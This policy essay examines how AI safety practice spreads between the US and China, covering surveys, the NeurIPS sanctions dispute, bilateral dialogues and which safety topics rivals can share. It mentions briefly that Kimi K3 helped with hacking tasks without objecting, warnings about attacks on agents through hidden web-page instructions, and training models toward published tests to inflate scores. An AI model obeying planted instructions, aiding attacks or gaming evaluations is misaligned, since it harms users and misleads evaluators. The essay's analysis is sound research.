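A lack of regulation does not by itself explain much about how far safety practice has spread. China regulates chatbots more closely than the American federal government does, and Mistral works under the European Union's AI law. But it matters what the rules require. The China Media Project points out that Chinese safety standards also test whether a model's answers are politically acceptable. A company can therefore spend heavily on compliance without checking whether its model could help someone make a weapon. Regulation aimed at severe risks does seem to work. According to the Future of Life Institute, American companies expanded their safety frameworks as deadlines under European and state laws approached.

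Meta, Alibaba and xAI could all afford more testing than they publish, so money isn't the main difference between these companies either. Money may matter more for independent researchers in China, since EconoTimes could find no figures on how much funding they receive.

Commercial pressure affects all AI companies, but it may affect Chinese companies more. Several of them win users by giving away strong models, and a policy that delays the release of weights conflicts with that strategy. The four American companies that weakened their pledges to pause faced a similar conflict, and some cited what their competitors might do.

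Priorities also differ. According to Concordia AI, a state-affiliated think tank in China acknowledged the risk of losing control of advanced AI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. Chinese agencies respond faster to risks they can already see. When OpenClaw, a program that lets AI agents run a user's computer, became popular in the spring of 2026, the national cybersecurity team warned of attacks through hidden instructions on web pages. The Ministry of State Security issued guidance called the "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", and the phrase soon had more than a million views on one social network. In September, when Amodei and other American AI leaders called for slower development, China's foreign ministry called the idea "fearmongering" (Lee, 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). President Trump also opposed a slowdown.

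The remaining possibility is that too few researchers moved. If safety practice depended heavily on returnees, Chinese companies with more of them at the top should be more careful. Moonshot's founder is a returnee, but its Kimi K3 helped with hacking tasks without objecting. Z.ai, which grew out of Tsinghua, scored highest of the three Chinese companies in the index and resisted jailbreaks relatively well. Two companies are too few to prove much, and Moonshot's founder left America before there were any safety frameworks to bring back.

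Yao Shunyu's move from OpenAI to Tencent offers a better test, because OpenAI had published its framework well before he left. He had therefore worked at a laboratory that tested models for dangerous abilities before release, and he now has a senior post at one of the nine companies that SemiAnalysis reviewed. If Tencent begins to delay models after bad test results while similar Chinese companies do not, that would be some of the first direct evidence that a researcher had carried costly safety practice to China. If Tencent only builds better models, the case will look more like Slater's mill.

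## What researchers report, and what contact between safety experts survives

Career records show where researchers went, but not who considered leaving and stayed, or who stopped working with colleagues in China. Surveys and interviews can reveal both, although what people say they might do is a poor predictor of what they will do.

### Fear, intentions and moves

For *Caught in the Crossfire*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. The Department of Justice ended its China Initiative while the survey was running. Of the respondents, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, 65% worried about collaborating with China, 61% had thought about leaving the United States, and 42% were afraid of conducting research. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more.

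Thinking about leaving falls well short of planning to leave. In the same survey, 89% said they wanted to contribute to American leadership in science, and Xie and colleagues note that only a very small share of Chinese-American scientists have returned to China. One respondent had quit his university post because of what he saw as an "anti-Chinese atmosphere". He wrote that his family would have left for good if the pandemic had not stopped international travel and he had not been an American citizen. Sheehan and Zhuang's 100 AI researchers were a different group, which included company staff, but only 13 of them had left American institutions after six years.

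The survey probably overstates the fear. No national list of these scientists exists, so Xie and colleagues could not draw a random sample. They ran the survey for the Asian American Scholar Forum, a non-profit that formed after the arrest of Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT. (Prosecutors dropped all charges against him a year later.) Frightened scientists had more reason to answer, and some may have exaggerated. Suppose those who had thought about leaving were twice as likely to answer as everyone else. The true share, *p*, would then satisfy

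2*p* / (2*p* + 1 − *p*) = 0.61, so *p* ≈ 0.44.

Even with a bias that large, more than two in five would have considered leaving.

Xie and colleagues also used the affiliations on more than 2.3 million papers to estimate how many scientists had moved back to China. By 2018, the number of junior scientists returning each year was four to five times its 2005–2010 level. By 2021, it was five to six times that level, except in the life sciences. Returns kept rising after the prosecutions began, but most of the increase came earlier, which agrees with Flynn and colleagues' finding that the change began before the main restrictions. These figures are not adjusted for the number of Chinese scientists abroad, which was presumably growing too.

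The survey may be better evidence about contact between researchers than about migration. Of the 445 respondents who intended to avoid federal grants, 84% feared legal liability for mistakes on forms, and 66% worried that working with Chinese researchers would put them under suspicion. A scientist can reduce the second worry by ending the collaboration, without moving. But nobody asked the respondents about safety research, and the survey excluded company staff, who know most about training and testing the largest models.

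### Colleagues who keep their distance

Some researchers describe avoiding contact. In The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026), Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University, said he saw "very few, if any, collaborations" between the United States and China, and that people worried even about giving a talk at a Chinese university. A professor at an American public university was very careful with Chinese colleagues although his research is public. He also found it hard to get any applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University.

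A journalist chose these few people, and publication records are more mixed. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney, who analysed 1.4 million papers, told The Wire China that American-Chinese collaboration on AI peaked in 2019. However, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) reports that China became American researchers' most frequent foreign partner in AI safety in 2017 and still was in 2022. Safety collaboration therefore survived the first two years of Proclamation 10043, though a country can stay first in the ranking while the number of joint papers falls. Most American safety papers have no foreign author.

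The Wire China's interviewees describe a general loss of contact, some of which might have involved safety, but none mentions a safety exchange that a restriction stopped. The AI evidence is therefore anecdotal and weaker than the evidence on nuclear weapons, where political pressure after the Cox report demonstrably ended exchanges between laboratories.

### The NeurIPS dispute

Conferences are one of the main places where researchers from both countries still meet. On 23 March 2026 the organisers of NeurIPS, the machine learning conference whose authors Ma and Yang counted, announced in a handbook that they would not review papers from institutions under American sanctions. The handbook linked to a government database that includes Huawei, SenseTime and dozens of other Chinese organisations.

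The China Association for Science and Technology, an influential state-backed federation, called for a boycott and withdrew funding for scientists who wanted to attend. Some senior researchers resigned in protest, according to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). The organisers reversed the rule four days after publishing the handbook. NeurIPS (2026) apologised, took responsibility and said that a miscommunication with its legal team had led it to link to a much broader set of restrictions than the conference had to follow.

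As of April, the Chinese federation still refused to count NeurIPS 2026 papers as achievements when it assessed scientists. One Chinese scientist who had helped run earlier conferences said that many of his peers would not submit papers because they feared this would look "politically incorrect" and harm their careers. Chinese scientific bodies began asking the organisers of domestic conferences how to make those conferences more competitive.

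A four-day American rule thus led to a much longer Chinese penalty. The dispute affected both capability and safety research, since NeurIPS publishes both. Papers will still reach readers in Shanghai, but researchers will lose conversations, which matter more for whichever kind of knowledge is harder to write down. The boycott also complicates measurement, because if Chinese researchers stay away, their share of NeurIPS authors could fall in 2026 without anyone changing jobs.

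This year's main conference runs in Sydney from 6 to 12 December, with smaller meetings in Atlanta and Paris. A researcher who can't get an American visa may be able to present her work in Sydney or Paris. That doesn't help an engineer at Alibaba or DeepSeek whose government won't let her travel, because the Chinese approval rule covers trips to any country.

### Dialogues between scientists and between governments

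Contact about safety ranges from unofficial meetings between scientists to work involving governments. In the International Dialogues on AI Safety, Western and Chinese scientists meet unofficially and publish joint statements. At a meeting in Venice, they proposed research on how to verify other countries' claims about their AI systems. About 30 countries, including the United States and China, worked on the first international scientific report on AI safety, published in 2024. In August 2026, American and Chinese officials and think tanks discussed AI at a semi-official dialogue in Beijing, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026).

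Government testing bodies have worked together more closely, but mostly among allies. The British and American institutes tested OpenAI's o1 model together in 2024. That year an international network of such institutes also ran a joint testing trial, using software developed by Britain and Singapore. Joint testing lets institutes compare methods and correct one another's mistakes, but China was not among the network's founding members.

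Official talks between Washington and Beijing have had difficulty bringing the right people together. When the two governments met in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans sent technical experts, while the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. In May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to new talks, which Chen (2026), in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, describes as the first official talks devoted to AI since Trump returned to office. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry placed them within the trade negotiations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side.

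In late September the US and Chinese governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel to warn each other of AI incidents. Their statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the White House uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, where Beijing uses "AI". Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

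That exchange would be the most direct official attempt so far to share AI safety practice between the two countries. It is unclear whether the exchange has begun. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later and agreed, according to Bessent, that a human should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. His account, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), mentions neither the testing exchange nor the channel. The presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

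A developer that reports a serious incident through a warning channel also reveals something about what its model can do and where its defences failed. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials believe safety talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can presumably see this too, which gives them a reason to say little.

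Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies able to evaluate models and act on the results, the leaders' agreement will produce "a channel rather than a process". Both countries have testing bodies, so the necessary people exist. But if Ding is right that complex safety methods spread through long contact between experts, even frequent meetings between a treasury secretary and a vice-premier can't replace that contact.

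### Whether limits on people are worth the cost

Supporters of restrictions argue that they protect secrets and delay competitors. According to RAND, a lead of even a few months could matter a great deal if progress at the best laboratories speeds up. A laboratory with a secure lead might also spend part of it on testing, because no competitor is about to overtake it. The conviction of the former Google engineer Linwei Ding showed that the risk of losing secrets is real. After six years of visa bans, the best open-weight Chinese model is only about three months behind the best public American ones, but supporters can reply that the gap might have been smaller without the bans.

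Zwetsloot objects that limits on the movement of talent mostly fail when only one country imposes them, and the students who chose other English-speaking countries over America partly support his view. If allies adopted the same limits, students would lose that alternative, but safety researchers would also find it harder to meet in London or Singapore.

The disagreement depends largely on what an excluded researcher would have learned. An engineer who has spent two years on a company's unpublished training methods could give away many secrets when he goes home. A doctoral student who works only on published methods gives away few, and Proclamation 10043 mainly affects researchers like her.

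### Which safety topics rivals can share

RAND and Bucknall et al. look at what researchers work on together rather than at their nationality, and ask which safety topics experts can discuss without making a rival more capable.

RAND's 2025 commentary explains how safety work can improve capability. Developers can use human feedback to make a model follow any set of values, including the Chinese Communist Party's. They can also use a test of a model's hacking ability to train it to hack. Interpretability research, which tries to explain how a model works internally, has occasionally inspired more efficient designs, which would help Chinese companies that are short of chips. A government with more controllable AI may also use it in riskier places. American officials had a similar worry about the readiness of Pakistan's weapons.

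RAND therefore considers non-technical subjects safer to discuss, such as ways of managing risk, "red lines" beyond which a model needs more scrutiny, incident reporting, and the practical lessons of running a safety institute. Americans could learn from such talks too, since in early 2025 all three of China's AI regulations required some form of incident reporting, while American officials were still discussing how to design it.

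Bucknall and colleagues are more willing to consider technical work. They assessed four areas for the risk that cooperation would advance AI everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose other secrets, or give a rival a chance to do harm.

| Area of cooperation | Advances AI everywhere | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives an opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
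| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Protocols are written procedures, such as risk frameworks and shared definitions of an incident. They rank as safest because they mostly record what both sides already know. The main danger is political, since governments and companies sometimes use international standards to favour their own interests.

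Verification means checking a claim, such as that a company trained a model with no more than a certain amount of computing power. The parties can agree in advance on what an inspector may see. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries fly over one another's territory with sensors of a fixed resolution, so each knows what the others' cameras can pick up. An inspector in a data centre might still notice how its security works, and a rival that helped design the checking software could hide a flaw in it and use that flaw to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the software in public and paying people who find flaws.

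Evaluations are harder to share because testers must get the best possible performance out of a model to find out what it could do if misused. Researchers discovered that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers. This helped testers, and some developers later built the instruction into their products. Tests for biological or nuclear dangers may also require secret knowledge about weapons. Tests for false or biased answers are much less risky to share.

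Infrastructure covers shared computers and software. A cluster of chips built for safety work can also train other models, and a partner could tamper with it. Simple testing software is less worrying.

These ratings are the judgement of a group of specialists in early 2025, not measurements. Bucknall and colleagues deliberately left out the benefits of cooperation, so joint work on a low-risk topic may still achieve little. They conclude only that protocols and verification are easier to cooperate on than evaluations or infrastructure, and they don't rule out work on those two.

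Leaving out the benefits matters because protocols, the safest topic, also need contact least. They can be shared as documents, and DeepSeek may have learned about risk frameworks from a text that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI had adapted. A tester's skill in drawing out a model's hidden abilities is harder to write down, and it belongs to the riskier category of evaluations, as does the exchange of testing practice that Bessent announced. Governments that keep to the safest topics will mostly share information their rivals could have read.

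### Ways to keep safety contact open

**Exemptions in visa and export rules.** An exemption could let a researcher from a barred Chinese university spend several years in an American safety team. This would preserve long personal contact, including the apprenticeship through which people learn habits of caution. Proclamation 10043 already exempts fields that officials consider irrelevant to military-civil fusion, but officials would have to include AI safety among those fields, and the line between relevant and irrelevant work is hard to draw, as it is with human feedback.

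Once admitted, the researcher might also learn about training informally from colleagues. An exemption for particular topics, such as incident reporting or verification, would let less know-how leak than one for anybody with "safety" in their job title, since employers could add the word to other titles. Export rules already allow published research to be shared, so changing them would matter mainly for unpublished testing methods, where the risk of a leak is greater. An American exemption also cannot make the Chinese government let its own experts leave.

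People who couldn't meet in California can meet in Singapore or Paris. Judging by Collins's laser builders, people can learn a surprising amount from short visits, especially if they stay in touch afterwards. But conversations are difficult to supervise, and American export rules still apply when an American engineer describes controlled technology to a Chinese colleague abroad. If the Chinese government won't let its experts travel, AI researchers could meet in China, as Hecker's nuclear specialists did, provided fear of suspicion at home doesn't keep Americans from going.

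In a secondment, an expert works in a foreign organisation for months and then returns to her employer. The best precedent is the Chinese nuclear specialists who spent time at the American regulator, because they had senior safety posts to go back to. A secondment would pass on more of the judgement and routine that documents leave out than any of the other arrangements, but it could also leak the most technical know-how. Hecker's Chinese visitors took home better experimental discipline, which helped their weapon laboratories.

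Hosting visitors at a government testing institute could reduce the leak of technical know-how. They would see how the staff choose tests and argue about results, but not how a company trains its models. The institute would have to keep visitors away from unreleased models, or developers would stop supplying those models. Choosing visitors from companies that release models would also help, because their employers can act on what they learn.

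Published testing tools such as Britain's *Inspect* and Singapore's *Project Moonshot* let anyone run standard tests without a visa, a licence or a meeting, so codified knowledge keeps spreading at almost no cost. A developer could also train a model towards a published test, either to gain a dangerous ability or just to score better. Publishers can reduce that risk by releasing the software but keeping the most sensitive questions private. Bucknall and colleagues mention early trials of secure systems in which testers can examine a model without revealing their questions.

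Tools of this kind can't show a new user whether she has run the test properly. A publisher could help by giving public, written answers to foreign users' questions, which would do part of what the telephone did for Collins's laser builders. A tester in Hangzhou could ask about an odd result, and officials in Washington could read the reply.
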